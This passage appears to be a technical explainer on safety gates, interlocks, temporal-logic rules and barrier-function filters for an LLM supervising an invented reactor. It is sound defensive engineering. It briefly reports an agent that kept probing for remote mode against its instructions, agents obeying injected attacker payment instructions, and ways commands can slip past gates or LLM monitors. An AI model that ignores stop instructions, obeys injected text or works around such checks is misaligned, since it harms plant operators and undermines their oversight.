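The second limit does not carry over directly to a setpoint, whose rate of change is zero between commands and infinite when it jumps to a new value. Engineers can use a maximum step and a minimum wait instead. In the invented reactor, the supervisor may raise the setpoint by at most 2 °C at a time and must wait at least 10 minutes between increases. The rule does not apply to decreases, because the supervisor may need to cool an overheating batch quickly.

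In Li and colleagues' system, an LLM proposes new settings for the controller, and a simulation tests them before they take effect. The limits are one of three tests that a proposal must pass:

$$\text{Approve} = C_{\text{safe}} \wedge P_{\text{improved}} \wedge S_{\text{robust}},$$

where $\wedge$ means "and". $C_{\text{safe}}$ is true if the motors stay within their limits throughout the simulation. $S_{\text{robust}}$ is true if the film's tension and speed stay close enough to their targets even when the simulation's physical parameters are wrong by a stated amount. $P_{\text{improved}}$ is true if the new settings perform better than the current ones.

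The reactor's gate should not copy $P_{\text{improved}}$, because it would then reject a change that made the process safer but slower. The gate should also avoid mixing units as Li and colleagues do when they combine an error in newtons, an overshoot in percent and a settling time in seconds into a single number. In their comparison of three controllers, the overshoot was between 14 and 16 while the error was about 0.5, so the overshoot would largely decide the result.

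Small steps can still add up. A cumulative limit catches them by adding the proposed increase to all the increases in the past hour. The reactor's rule blocks an increase if

$$(v - v_{\text{now}}) + \sum_{i} \Delta_i > 4 \text{ °C},$$

where $v_{\text{now}}$ is the current setpoint and each $\Delta_i$ is an increase made in the last 60 minutes. Suppose the supervisor raises the setpoint from 80 °C to 82 °C at 9:00 and to 84 °C at 9:10. At 9:20 it proposes 86 °C. This is below 88 °C, the step is only 2 °C and ten minutes have passed, but the hour's total would be 6 °C, so the gate blocks it.

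The hour must be rolling. If the total reset at the start of each hour, the supervisor could raise the setpoint by 4 °C just before 10:00 and by another 4 °C soon after. A rolling limit slows a climb but doesn't stop it. The supervisor could reach 86 °C at 10:01 and 88 °C at 10:11, 71 minutes after the first step instead of 30. A separate limit on the total change for the whole batch would stop the climb. Joo and Kim's software limits the size of changes, enforces a waiting time between them, and checks whether a person has recently changed anything in the plant.

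### Conditions and duties

The reactor's next rule depends on the plant's state, because it forbids feed unless the stirrer is turning. The gate blocks "set feed rate" with $v > 0$ unless the sensor on the stirrer's shaft has shown at least 60 turns a minute within the last five seconds. Setting the rate to zero is always allowed, so the supervisor can always stop the feed.

The gate tests this condition only when a command arrives. If the stirrer fails after the feed has started, there is no new command to block, so the rule must be paired with a requirement to stop the feed.

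The hazard analysis produced a similar duty, which is to cut the feed within 10 seconds of losing cooling. Engineers can write it in temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\text{cooling lost} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,10]}\ \text{feed} = 0\big)$$

- $\mathbf{G}$ ("globally") means that the part in brackets must hold at every moment.
- "Cooling lost" is true when the flow of cooling water is below a set minimum.
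- The arrow $\rightarrow$ means "if the left side is true, the right side must be too".
- $\mathbf{F}_{[0,10]}$ ("finally") means "at some moment between 0 and 10 seconds from now".
- "Feed = 0" is true when the flow meter on the feed line reads zero.

Signal temporal logic can express rules about measured quantities and times in seconds. *ClarifySTL* (2026) describes it as widely used for physical systems under computer control. Most work on LLM agents uses other kinds of temporal logic, according to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026). The two main kinds represent time as separate steps, so they can easily express "ask for confirmation before the next write" but are awkward for "within 10 seconds".

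The formula has a flaw that is easy to miss. If the feed ran for nine seconds, paused for one and then repeated this cycle, it would always be zero at some moment in the next 10 seconds. The formula would be true while the vessel filled with reagent. A second $\mathbf{G}$ fixes this:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\text{cooling lost} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,10]}\,\mathbf{G}_{[0,60]}\ \text{feed} = 0\big)$$

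Now the feed must reach zero within 10 seconds and stay there for the next 60. The outer $\mathbf{G}$ applies at every moment, so the 60 seconds keep restarting while the cooling is off.

A program can only check what has already happened, so it can test whether the cooling has been off for the past 10 seconds without the feed once reaching zero. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, past-time logic can express similar deadlines, such as an alarm that must sound within a set number of steps. However, the plain version of this logic cannot add numbers, so a total over a rolling window, like the reactor's cumulative limit, needs a richer language or a workaround.

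The backward-looking test becomes true only after the plant has missed the deadline. It can raise an alarm, but an interlock or other equipment has to carry out the duty. Controlling the AI system's output does not solve this either. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents software that applies rules about the order of commands as an LLM generates output, and reports that its agents always followed the rules on several benchmarks. Such software can stop an LLM from sending commands in the wrong order, but it cannot close a stuck feed valve.

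The reactor now has five rules:

| Rule | Applies to | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute limit | Any temperature setpoint | Block if above 88 °C |
| Rate limit | An increase in the setpoint | Block if more than 2 °C, or less than 10 minutes after the last increase |
| Cumulative limit | An increase in the setpoint | Block if increases within 60 minutes would total more than 4 °C |
| Condition | Any feed rate above zero | Block unless a recent reading shows the stirrer turning |
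| Duty | The plant, whatever the supervisor sends | Feed must stop within 10 seconds of losing cooling |

### When a fact is missing

"No feed while the stirrer is stopped" and "no feed until the stirrer is turning" look like the same rule. They differ when the gate does not know whether the stirrer is turning. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe software of that name that makes this distinction in rules for LLM agents. A FORBIDDEN rule blocks a command while its condition is true, and a PRECONDITION rule blocks a command until its condition is true. If the shaft sensor fails and sends nothing, neither "stopped" nor "turning" is established:

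| Shaft sensor | FORBIDDEN: no feed while the stirrer is stopped | PRECONDITION: no feed until the stirrer is turning |
|---|---|---|
| Shows turning | Feed allowed | Feed allowed |
| Shows stopped | Feed blocked | Feed blocked |
| Sends nothing | Feed allowed | Feed blocked |

The reactor's rule should therefore be a PRECONDITION, which is the preferred type in NOMOS for clauses about confirmation and authorisation. However, nine of the ten rules NOMOS produced for a simulated airline have the type FORBIDDEN.

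The same difference can appear inside a single rule set. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) includes rules for an agent that edits medical records. Two of them check whether the user has confirmed a change. If that information is missing, one rule blocks the change and the other does nothing. The change is still blocked while both rules are in place, but someone who later deleted the first as a duplicate would remove that protection.

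The command itself can also lack information. Many programming languages have a special value, "not a number", for the result of a failed calculation, and any test of whether it is larger or smaller than a number comes out false. If the supervisor sent this value as a setpoint, a rule that blocked values above 88 would let it through, while a rule that allowed only values up to 88 would block it.

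A PRECONDITION rule does not help if the sensor is wrong. If a shaft sensor froze at 100 turns a minute, its readings would satisfy the rule even with the stirrer stopped. They would also pass the five-second limit if each one had a new timestamp. Engineers could compare the sensor's readings with the motor's power consumption, which would normally change if the shaft stopped turning the liquid.

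For duties, the safe choice is to treat missing information as a sign of failure. If the cooling-water meter sends nothing, the interlock should act as though cooling has failed. This will sometimes stop a batch that is running normally, and engineers have to weigh that against the risk of feeding reagent into a vessel with no cooling.

### Permitted commands, forbidden commands and four tiers

Permitting only listed commands stops even dangers that nobody foresaw, but in practice a gate needs prohibitions as well. If $P$ is the list of permitted command names, then

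$$\text{admit the command} \iff c \in P \text{ and no rule } r(c, v, s, h) \text{ is true}.$$

For the reactor, $P$ might contain "set temperature setpoint", "set feed rate" and "start charge". The rules then exclude dangerous values and conditions. "Bypass the trip" is not in $P$, so the gate would block it even without a rule. An explicit ban is still useful because it keeps working if someone later adds the command to $P$ by mistake.

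Joo and Kim's software starts from a permitted list. It first checks whether the proposed command addresses a point in the control system that is allowed for that run, and then checks limits. Mondl and colleagues use the opposite default. Their base rule permits every action, and further rules forbid particular ones. If someone gave the medical agent a new tool without writing a specific rule for it, the rules would allow most uses of that tool. Permitting actions by default is a poor choice for a plant, where a supplier's update can add commands that no engineer has reviewed.

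"Allow" and "block" do not cover duties or actions that need approval. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, use four tiers. Their example is an AI assistant that resolves clashes in a user's calendar and emails the people affected. They adapted STPA to find what could go wrong, such as the assistant revealing a private medical appointment to colleagues. They then turned each requirement into a precise specification. One restricts where private data may go, and another requires an email to every attendee directly after each change to an event. The tiers apply equally well to the reactor:

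| Tier | Calendar assistant | Invented reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Sending private details to someone not entitled to see them | Any write to the trip |
| Require | One email to each attendee after a change | Stopping the feed when cooling fails |
| Allow | The first such email, without asking the user | Lowering the setpoint by 2 °C |
| Confirm | Including private information in an email | Starting a batch with a new recipe |

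Doshi and colleagues want people to confirm only ambiguous or high-stakes actions. They also note that in safety-critical settings it may be appropriate to give an AI agent very limited autonomy, or not to use one at all.

To check their specifications, they built a model of the assistant in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. The model contains the tools, the messages and labels that mark data as private or untrusted. The Alloy Analyzer then searches every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length for one in which private data reaches the wrong person. It quickly found such sequences without the rules and found none with them. Under the rules, the assistant could still create an event, move it and email the participants.

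This result applies to the model rather than a working assistant, and Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the software that would enforce the rules. A longer sequence could still contain a violation. The labels also have to be correct, so the researchers propose requiring tool suppliers to declare them.

Engineers could use the same method on the reactor before connecting anything. If they modelled the stirrer, the feed and the conditional rule, and asked for a sequence that ends with reagent flowing into an unstirred vessel, the Analyzer would quickly find one in which the stirrer starts, the feed starts and then the stirrer fails. This is the gap in the conditional rule described earlier. The Analyzer could not find a hazard that depends on something missing from the model, such as an operator connecting the wrong drum.

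### Turning a written policy into rules

Plants already have written procedures, often hundreds of pages long, and translating them by hand is slow. NOMOS and Mondl and colleagues' system both use an LLM to do much of the translation and conventional software to enforce the result. Neither study involved a plant, but the systems' errors are relevant to anyone translating plant procedures this way.

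NOMOS works in four passes. It first splits the policy into clauses. An LLM then proposes rules for each clause, using only conditions from a fixed vocabulary, such as "the user has not confirmed". Because the LLM's answers vary, NOMOS runs the second pass five times and keeps the rules that a majority of runs produce. In the third pass, conventional software checks that each rule can work, and repairs or rejects those that cannot. The last pass writes out each surviving rule with the sentence it came from, so that a person can compare the two.

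Yu and colleagues tested NOMOS on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. The third pass found structural defects in 29 of the 79 proposed airline rules (36.7%) and 7 of the 53 proposed shop rules (13.2%). In one case, the shop's policy required the agent to authenticate the user at the start of a conversation. The LLM turned this into a rule that blocked every command until the user was authenticated, including the two commands that perform authentication, so the agent could never have done anything. A reactor rule would have the same defect if it blocked every command, including "start cooling pump", until cooling water was flowing.

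Other proposed rules depended on information that the command did not contain. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks in a separate test, 8 of the 14 airline rules that got through could not function, nor could 3 of the 5 shop rules. In other tests, which used simulated attacks, some faulty rules never blocked anything. This is worse than blocking everything, because people may never notice the fault.

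A rule can also pass every structural check and still have the wrong meaning. One policy for a telephone company required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. NOMOS produced a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they should be sent. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying recorded conversations in which an unguarded agent had completed its task. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in those conversations. Plant engineers could similarly replay the commands from a year of good batches and investigate any rule that would have blocked many of them.

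With the finished rules in place, the share of the agent's changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. Yu and colleagues measured this with hand-written rules that were separate from those NOMOS produced. Part of the airline's improvement came from the agent making fewer changes, 116 instead of 353. But the agent also completed slightly more of its tasks, so the gate did not reduce violations simply by preventing useful work. Of the 40 violations that remained for the shop, 21 were of two clauses for which NOMOS had produced no rule.

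People still have to write the policy, choose the vocabulary and program the test for each condition. They also have to list which commands can make each condition true or false and which information each condition needs. For a plant, this is most of the work. Once engineers have decided how to establish that the stirrer is turning, they can write "no feed until the stirrer is turning" in a minute. NOMOS would save almost no work on the reactor's five rules, though it might help with a large site's procedures.

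Mondl and colleagues translate policies into Cedar, a permissions language released by Amazon Web Services. An LLM drafts the rules. Conventional software then checks them for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that can never apply, and a second LLM judges whether they match the original text. The first LLM revises its draft until the rules pass.

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) gives an 88-rule policy for medical-record agents and implements 23 of the rules in hand-written code. Mondl and colleagues used this policy in their test, replaying 300 recorded runs on ordinary tasks in which the agent had already been subject to those 23 rules and had broken none of them. The Cedar rules blocked 167 of the runs (55.7%), which they attribute to the Cedar rules covering more of the policy than the 23 hand-coded ones.

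A high block rate is weak evidence of good translation. The Cedar rules blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to change a record, but a single rule against all changes would have blocked all 86. The two rules that fired most often require the user's confirmation before a change, and in a replayed recording the agent cannot go back and ask for it. Mondl and colleagues measured coverage but not how much useful work the agent could still do, and they report no defect rate to compare with that of NOMOS.

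Some rules came from the earlier study's program code because the policy's text did not contain the details. Cedar does not store earlier commands, so separate software had to work out facts such as "this repeats an earlier change" and pass them to Cedar. Engineers using Cedar for the reactor's cumulative limit would likewise have to calculate the hour's total outside it. Mondl and colleagues list rules about the order of actions as future work.

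### Vague terms

Four of the eight sections in the medical policy produced no Cedar rules, because they cover matters such as how the agent presents itself and explains its reasoning. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* likewise concludes that simple checks can enforce many requirements but that some still depend on a model's judgement.

Some clauses fall between these extremes and become checkable once someone chooses a number. The medical policy requires the agent to retrieve only the information it needs. The Cedar version bans requests for more than 50 records at a time. That number doesn't appear in the policy, and a comment in the code labels the limit a heuristic. An agent that needs one record could request 49 and pass the check while breaking the policy.

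In a plant, engineers can often derive the number from physics. Suppose the reactor's procedure says "feed the reagent slowly". If each kilogram of reagent releases 500 kJ and the cooling can remove 1,000 kJ a minute, the highest safe feed rate is

$$\frac{1{,}000 \text{ kJ/min}}{500 \text{ kJ/kg}} = 2 \text{ kg/min}.$$

If a partly blocked pipe halves the cooling, the limit falls to 1 kg a minute. A rule that recalculates the limit from the measured cooling is much better than a fixed figure. But the rule assumes that the reagent reacts as fast as it enters. If the reaction is slower, unreacted reagent builds up, so the reactor also needs a limit on how much unreacted reagent it may hold.

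A requirement with exact numbers can still be ambiguous. *ClarifySTL* gives the example of a vehicle whose engine speed "should remain below 2700 rpm within four seconds" whenever the vehicle exceeds a certain speed. This could mean that the engine must stay below 2,700 rpm for four seconds, or that it has four seconds to drop below 2,700 rpm. In temporal logic, the first reading uses $\mathbf{G}_{[0,4]}$ and the second uses $\mathbf{F}_{[0,4]}$. *ClarifySTL* proposes that an LLM settle such questions with the user before it translates a requirement. This is much safer than letting the LLM guess, because either formula would pass a syntax check.

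Some rules that a machine could check exist only as written policy. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes an LLM agent that runs a machine for coating mirrors. The control software enforces the machine's interlocks, but the operator applies the written limits on how fast the power may rise and how thick a coating may be. Engineers should record which rules exist only as written policy, or people may assume that the software enforces them all.

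### Rules that conflict

Two reasonable rules can together make a plant impossible to run. For example, one might forbid starting the stirrer until cooling water is flowing, to avoid mixing a reactive batch without cooling. Another might forbid opening the cooling water until the stirrer is turning, to avoid chilling still liquid against the vessel wall. After a shutdown, the supervisor could start neither. NOMOS would miss this deadlock because it checks each rule separately. Yu and colleagues built such a pair of rules, and the gate loaded them without reporting a problem.

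A conflict between a prohibition and a duty is more dangerous. Suppose an engineer tries to reduce valve wear by adding a rule that the supervisor must wait five minutes between feed-rate changes. If cooling fails one minute after a change, the rule blocks the command to stop the feed. The interlock should still stop it, but the plant has lost one of its two ways of doing so, and the loss may go unnoticed until the interlock fails too.

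Engineers can resolve such conflicts by narrowing the prohibition, in this case by applying the five-minute wait only to increases in feed rate. This is better than giving duties priority over all prohibitions, which is risky because the supervisor could then get a forbidden command through by wrongly concluding that it had a duty to send it. To find the conflicts, engineers can use a tool such as the Alloy Analyzer to check whether any state exists in which a duty requires a command and another rule blocks it.

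### A command's name and its physical effect

A gate checks a command's name and value, but the hazard comes from the command's effect on the plant. *OperAItor* (2026), a study of LLM agents running a simulated chemical process, points out that a command can name a real controller, stay within its range and still make matters worse or bring the plant closer to a trip. Rejecting every command would prevent this, but the agent could then never help the plant recover.

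Several commands can have the same effect. In the invented reactor, the supervisor can heat the contents by raising the setpoint, feeding reagent faster, reducing the cooling or warming the cooling water. The 88 °C limit covers only the setpoint. Engineers therefore need to start from the effect, list every command that can produce it and write a rule for each.

One command can also have several effects. The airline's policy said that customers could not modify basic economy flights, and NOMOS applied this rule to the command that updates flights. But the same command also upgrades the cabin, which the policy allowed, so the gate blocked some legitimate upgrades. The rules that Yu and colleagues had written by hand contained the same mistake.

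A rule may also test something that is easier to check than the condition that matters. In simulated attacks on a banking agent, NOMOS blocked every payment to the attacker's account, because the policy allowed payments only to recipients whom the user had named or paid before. But in 8 of 288 runs, the agent obeyed the attacker's instruction to make a payment and sent the money to someone the user had paid before. NOMOS allowed these payments because it checked whether the recipient was familiar, not whether the user had requested the payment.

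Simulation can narrow the gap by predicting a command's effect. Vyas and colleagues suggest a logical check for changes of operating mode, such as switching to a backup pump, and a simulation for setpoint changes. This division makes sense because engineers can list which modes may follow which, while the effect of a setpoint depends on the state of the whole plant. *OperAItor* compares five ways of checking commands, including a second LLM, a simulation of the plant, and fixed rules with and without a prediction of the consequences.

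A simulation can also be wrong, so the fixed limits should apply even when it predicts no harm. It also helps to check afterwards that the command did what its name implies. Joo and Kim's software reads each value back after writing it, which confirms that the control system received the setpoint. To confirm that the plant responded, engineers would have to compare the temperature over the next few minutes with what they expected. If the supervisor lowers the setpoint and the contents keep getting hotter, the gate should block further increases in heating or feed until someone finds out why.

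## Where is the rule enforced, and what happens when it blocks a command?

The easiest place to put a rule is the prompt, the instructions an LLM receives before it answers. If engineers wrote "never feed reagent while the stirrer is stopped" there, a capable model would probably obey it almost every time. But a prompt only makes a forbidden command less likely, and it can't keep the feed valve shut if the model sends the command anyway.

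In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, the coating machine's software refused three uploads because it was in local mode. The LLM agent's instructions required it to stop, but it kept checking for remote mode. This did no harm because the software blocked the uploads regardless of what the agent did. Text from other people can also override a prompt. Vyas and colleagues call this a credible threat once an LLM reads plant documents, since someone could hide a command in a maintenance note.

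A model also can't apply a rule that depends on the plant's state if it doesn't receive that state. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) gives the example of "set machine speed to 100 RPM", which is safe when a protective light beam is clear and unsafe when something interrupts it. The study tested four LLMs on 15 such commands, each paired with one safe and one unsafe state. A model earned a point for a command only if it judged both cases correctly. Without the state, the two prompts in a pair are identical, so a model that answers consistently must get one of them wrong. With the rules and the state in the prompt, the models scored 13, 11, 4 and 0 out of 15.

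A conventional program that applied the rules scored 15. The same rules defined the correct answers, so this score confirms only that the program had enough information. The test and the models were small, and a larger model would probably do better. It would still be a poor place to enforce a rule, because on the rare occasion when it was wrong, the command would go through.

### Five places to stop a command

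Safety engineers rank ways of controlling a hazard. Removing the hazard comes first, then engineered safeguards, then procedures and warnings, which depend on people following them. A prompt belongs near the bottom of this ranking, with the warnings. The University of York's *New white paper* (2024) questions whether the popular idea of AI "guardrails" is too simple and looks to safety engineering for more specific and detailed ways to control risk.

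For a plant, the strongest option is to give the AI system no connection to the equipment. Engineers can also deny it permission to write, check its commands in a gate, limit what the conventional controllers accept, and rely on the safety instrumented system. Suppose the company that runs the invented reactor adds an AI assistant that should only read data and give advice. The assistant misreads a recipe and sends the command "set temperature setpoint to 120 °C":

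| Where the rule sits | What happens to the command | How it could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| No path | Data leaves the plant over a one-way link, so the command has no way in | A contractor's laptop joins the two networks |
| No write permission | The control system rejects it, because the assistant's account can only read | Someone gave the account write access during installation and forgot to remove it |
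| Command gate | The gate blocks it, because 120 °C is above the 88 °C limit | The gate restarted with an old rule file |
| Regulatory control layer | The temperature controller accepts no setpoint above 90 °C, so it holds 90 °C | An engineer raised that limit for a test |
| Safety instrumented system | The contents overheat, and the trip shuts off the heating at 110 °C | The trip fails |

The missing path and the missing permission would stop any command, including one that nobody had foreseen. The gate works only if its rule is correct. The controller's limit covers only one variable, and the trip acts only after the contents have overheated. But the trip is the only one of the five that responds to dangers no command caused, such as a failed cooling pump, so even a plant with strong controls on commands needs it.

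*A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of two of these methods in a physics laboratory, where an LLM agent writes and runs experiments on trapped ions. Wang and colleagues gave the agent no interface to the oven that supplies the atoms. The agent's scripts can name another hazardous device, a gas doser with a high-voltage line, but a filter rejects any script that operates it. A bug in the filter could therefore expose the doser but not the oven. Wang and colleagues also kept a route around the filter for developers during the first deployment. Engineers have to look for such routes before they rely on a filter.

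An AI supervisor that changes setpoints needs a path to them and permission to change them. Engineers can still withhold both for the trip, and use a gate and controller limits to restrict the commands the supervisor does need.

A limit in the controller also bounds how much harm a mistaken setpoint can do. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, describe a common design in which an LLM adjusts targets every few seconds or minutes while a conventional controller keeps the equipment stable many times a second. If the controller responds smoothly to its settings, an error $\delta$ in the LLM's output changes the controller's action by at most

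$$|\Delta u| \le L\,|\delta|,$$

where $L$ measures how strongly the controller reacts. Suppose the invented reactor's controller changes the heating by 3 kW for each degree of setpoint. The right setpoint is 80 °C and the controller accepts nothing above 90 °C, so a setpoint that is too high can add at most 30 kW. Without the limit, the error could be any size. Du and Chan present this reasoning as a template for design and not as a theorem, and they call the lack of formal stability proofs the field's central open problem.

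### Interlocks that apply to operators and AI alike

The mirror-coating machine uses several of these controls. It coats glass by sputtering, which knocks atoms off a solid target so that they settle on the glass in layers about a nanometre thick. The LLM agent writes recipes for the machine and submits them through 17 software tools. A separate controller runs the vacuum system, and the recipe computer can read that system's state but not change it.

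The machine's control software, and not the agent's, enforces the limits in five ways:

- The agent's server starts only if the installation has a licence for it.
- The agent's key gives it one of three levels of access. "Read" covers 12 tools for inspection, "Recipe" adds four for checking, uploading, starting and aborting recipes, and "Manual" adds direct commands to devices.
- The installation has its own ceilings, which can lower the access that any key gives.
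- The software checks every incoming command against the key's level.
- The interlocks act where commands reach the hardware.

The agent's commands pass through the same interlocks as commands from the operators' control panels, so an interlock that stops an operator also stops the agent. This is a good design because engineers have only one set of interlocks to maintain, and no command from the AI system can get through because a separate copy is outdated or incomplete. In the invented reactor, the stirrer interlock would go after the point where commands from the operators' screens and the AI supervisor join.

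Interlocks cover only what the machine can measure. The machine has no sensor to detect the glass, so when the operator forgot to load it, the agent's recipe ran to the end on an empty holder. Another recipe passed validation with no warnings but produced layers whose repeating pattern was about 20% too thick.

The agent may also fail to notice that an interlock has blocked its command. The tools reply as soon as the control software accepts a request, while an interlock's refusal appears later in the event log. In one case, the software accepted a badly formed command, discarded it and logged nothing, so the agent treated a power supply as on when it was off. An AI system therefore has to read the equipment's state after each command. If the connection fails, it shouldn't just resend the command, because the first one may have worked and a repeat could toggle a valve twice.

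Nobody deliberately tried to break these protections. The study's lead author owns the company that sells the control software, but the study does report 16 defects that the runs exposed, including several in the company's own products.

### When several layers share a fault

The layers protect the plant much less if one fault can defeat several of them, so risk calculations count only independent layers. If the AI supervisor, the gate and the temperature controller all use the same thermometer and it reads 15 °C too low, all three will treat an overheated batch as normal. The reactor's trip therefore has its own thermometer.

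Software can share a fault in less obvious ways. In the sputtering study, the configuration file had the labels of the argon and nitrogen valves swapped. The emulator, a program that imitates the machine, used the same file, so recipes looked correct in the emulator but would have opened the wrong valves on the machine. The safety layer could not detect the error. A person found it while preparing instructions for the agent. More tests in the emulator would not have revealed the error, because every test relied on the same wrong labels.

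Using one LLM to check another has a similar weakness, especially if both are copies of the same model. If the AI supervisor mistakes a real temperature rise for a faulty thermometer, a second copy reviewing its commands will quite likely make the same mistake. A different model may help, but less so if it reads the same data and the supervisor's explanation. A reviewing model could still usefully alert an operator to odd commands, as long as the plant's protection doesn't depend on it.

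### Checks on the current state and on the predicted one

A static check compares a command with fixed rules and the latest measurements. It takes very little time and always gives the same result for the same inputs. *APEXA* (2026) describes five such checks for an LLM agent at a synchrotron, a source of intense X-rays. Before a motor moves, software tests the limit switches, the permitted range, the speed, the duration of a manual move and whether a single move would cover more than half the range. These checks run on the server that controls the motors, so the agent can't skip them.

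The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), a study of airline customer service, read the current records but never change them or call another model. This restriction is useful in a plant too, because a gate that can only pass or refuse commands cannot create a dangerous one itself. A gate can also defer a command. The software in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) does this when critical information is missing, and asks a specific question. The invented reactor's gate could ask an operator whether the stirrer is turning and keep the feed blocked until the operator answers.

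Vyas and colleagues give the example of a plant in which a main pump empties three tanks, with a bypass pump as a spare. If the main pump fails, a static check can confirm that the LLM's proposed recovery route exists, that it names real equipment and that the valves match the route. But the check can't show how temperatures and levels will change over time.

Engineers can use a predictive check, which simulates how the plant's state would change under the proposed command and tests the result against limits. Rosenthal's software does this. Vyas and colleagues suggest also testing how long recovery takes, whether it lasts, and whether any valve reaches the end of its range.

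Suppose the AI supervisor in the invented reactor proposes a feed rate of 1.8 kg a minute. A static rule allows up to 2 kg, but a partly blocked pipe has halved the cooling to 500 kJ a minute. At 500 kJ a kilogram, the reaction would produce 900 kJ a minute. If warming the contents by 1 °C takes 500 kJ, the temperature would rise by

$$\frac{900 - 500}{500} = 0.8 \text{ °C a minute}.$$

Starting from 80 °C, a 30-minute simulation reaches 104 °C, so the check rejects the command. With a 15-minute simulation, which reaches only 92 °C, the check would allow the command. The simulation must run long enough for slow problems to appear and must include the reduced cooling. Engineers could add the measured cooling to the static rule, but a real plant has far more interactions than anyone could write as separate rules.

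Simulation has another limit when an AI system submits a whole program instead of a single command. Wang and colleagues simulate the agent's scripts before running them, but the simulated detector always returns a count of zero. If a script chooses its next step from that count, the simulation follows only one of the possible branches. The number of branches can double with each yes-or-no measurement. The filter is meant to reject such scripts, although unusual code could get past it. A reactor recipe that doubles the feed "if the temperature stays below 85 °C" would raise the same problem, and it would be safer for the AI supervisor to submit the second step separately, after the measurement.

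Engineers can also keep comparing the plant with the simulation's prediction after they allow a command. If the simulation predicted 83 °C after ten minutes and the contents are at 87 °C, the model is wrong somewhere, and the plant should stop the change before it reaches a limit.

### Replacing a command with the nearest safe one

Instead of blocking a command, a safety filter can change it by the smallest amount that makes it safe. Many filters use a control barrier function, a formula $h(x)$ that is zero or positive when the plant's state $x$ is safe, as *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) explains. The filter admits a command only if

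$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha\, h(x),$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number that engineers choose. In words, the plant may approach the limit, but it has to slow down as it gets closer.

For the invented reactor, let $h = 95 - T$, so that $h$ is the distance in degrees from the high alarm. Assume for simplicity that the command $u$ directly sets how fast the contents warm, in °C a minute. Then $h$ falls at the rate $u$, and the condition becomes

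$$u \le \alpha\,(95 - T).$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ per minute, and an AI supervisor that always asks for 1 °C a minute, the filter gives:

| Temperature | Fastest warming allowed | Command sent to the plant |
|---|---|---|
| 80 °C | 1.5 °C a minute | 1 °C a minute, unchanged |
| 90 °C | 0.5 °C a minute | 0.5 °C a minute |
| 95 °C | 0 | Hold the temperature |
| 97 °C | −0.2 °C a minute | Cool by 0.2 °C a minute |

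The last row is useful because it brings an overheated batch back to a safe temperature, which a rule that only blocked warming would not do. With several variables, software finds the safe command closest to the proposed one by minimising the squared difference between them, subject to the same kind of condition.

The guarantee assumes that the filter recalculates often enough. If engineers chose $\alpha = 0.5$, the filter would allow a rise of 2.5 °C a minute at 90 °C. Holding that command for five minutes would take the contents to 102.5 °C. In this simple model, the filter must recalculate at least every $1/\alpha$ minutes, which here is every two minutes.

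The plant must also be able to carry out the safe command. Suppose the reaction warms the contents by 1 °C a minute even with the cooling fully open. At 90 °C the filter allows at most 0.5 °C a minute, so no available command is safe. Engineers can avoid this by choosing a stricter $h$ that makes the filter act earlier, and they need a fallback in case it still happens. The model of the plant may also be slightly wrong. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) studies this problem.

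A filter can keep a plant within its limits and still control it badly. According to *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026), a controller that would normally bring the system to its target may fail to once a filter changes its commands, and the system can settle at an unwanted point instead. Lawan, Carrasco and Su (2026), in *Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)*, add that switching between the original and filtered commands can make a system unstable even if it would be stable under either alone. For linear systems with one limit, they show how to design a controller that stays safe without the filter ever having to act.

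Filters suit commands that set a quantity, such as heating or flow. Commands such as "bypass the trip" and "start charge" have no nearest safe version, so the gate should block them outright when a rule forbids them. When a filter changes a command, it should return the new value to the AI supervisor. Otherwise the supervisor might plan its next step for a batch at 90 °C when the contents have reached only 85 °C.

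### Simplex and shielding

Control engineers were pairing untrusted controllers with trusted ones long before LLMs. In the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, a sophisticated controller runs the system while a simpler monitor checks that the system stays within a safe envelope. If the monitor can no longer confirm this, a simple, well-tested controller takes over. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places this architecture among the forerunners of today's controls on AI agents. It also cites the reference monitor, an older idea from computer security, which must check every relevant access, resist tampering and be small enough for people to analyse. These requirements also suit a command gate.

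The difficult part of Simplex is deciding when to switch. If the invented reactor's heating jacket stays hot after the conventional controller takes over, the contents might warm by another 8 °C, so the monitor would have to switch by 87 °C to keep them below 95 °C. If it waited for the alarm, the conventional controller would take over too late to keep the batch below that limit.

Shielding applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning. Engineers write a formal safety rule and a simplified model of the system. Software then works out in advance which actions could lead to a state with no safe way out, and a "shield" removes or replaces those actions while the learned controller runs. The shield covers every future in its model, while a predictive check usually follows one expected future. But the number of states grows very quickly as engineers add variables, so the model often has to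 be crude. For a whole plant, a detailed simulation of one command may be more practical.

### Binding an approval to one command

For actions that need a person's approval, the gate also has to check that the command it receives is the one the person approved. Suppose a chemist approves a new recipe with a first charge of 20 kg, and the AI supervisor later changes the charge to 25 kg. If the gate has recorded only "new recipe approved", it will allow the larger charge.

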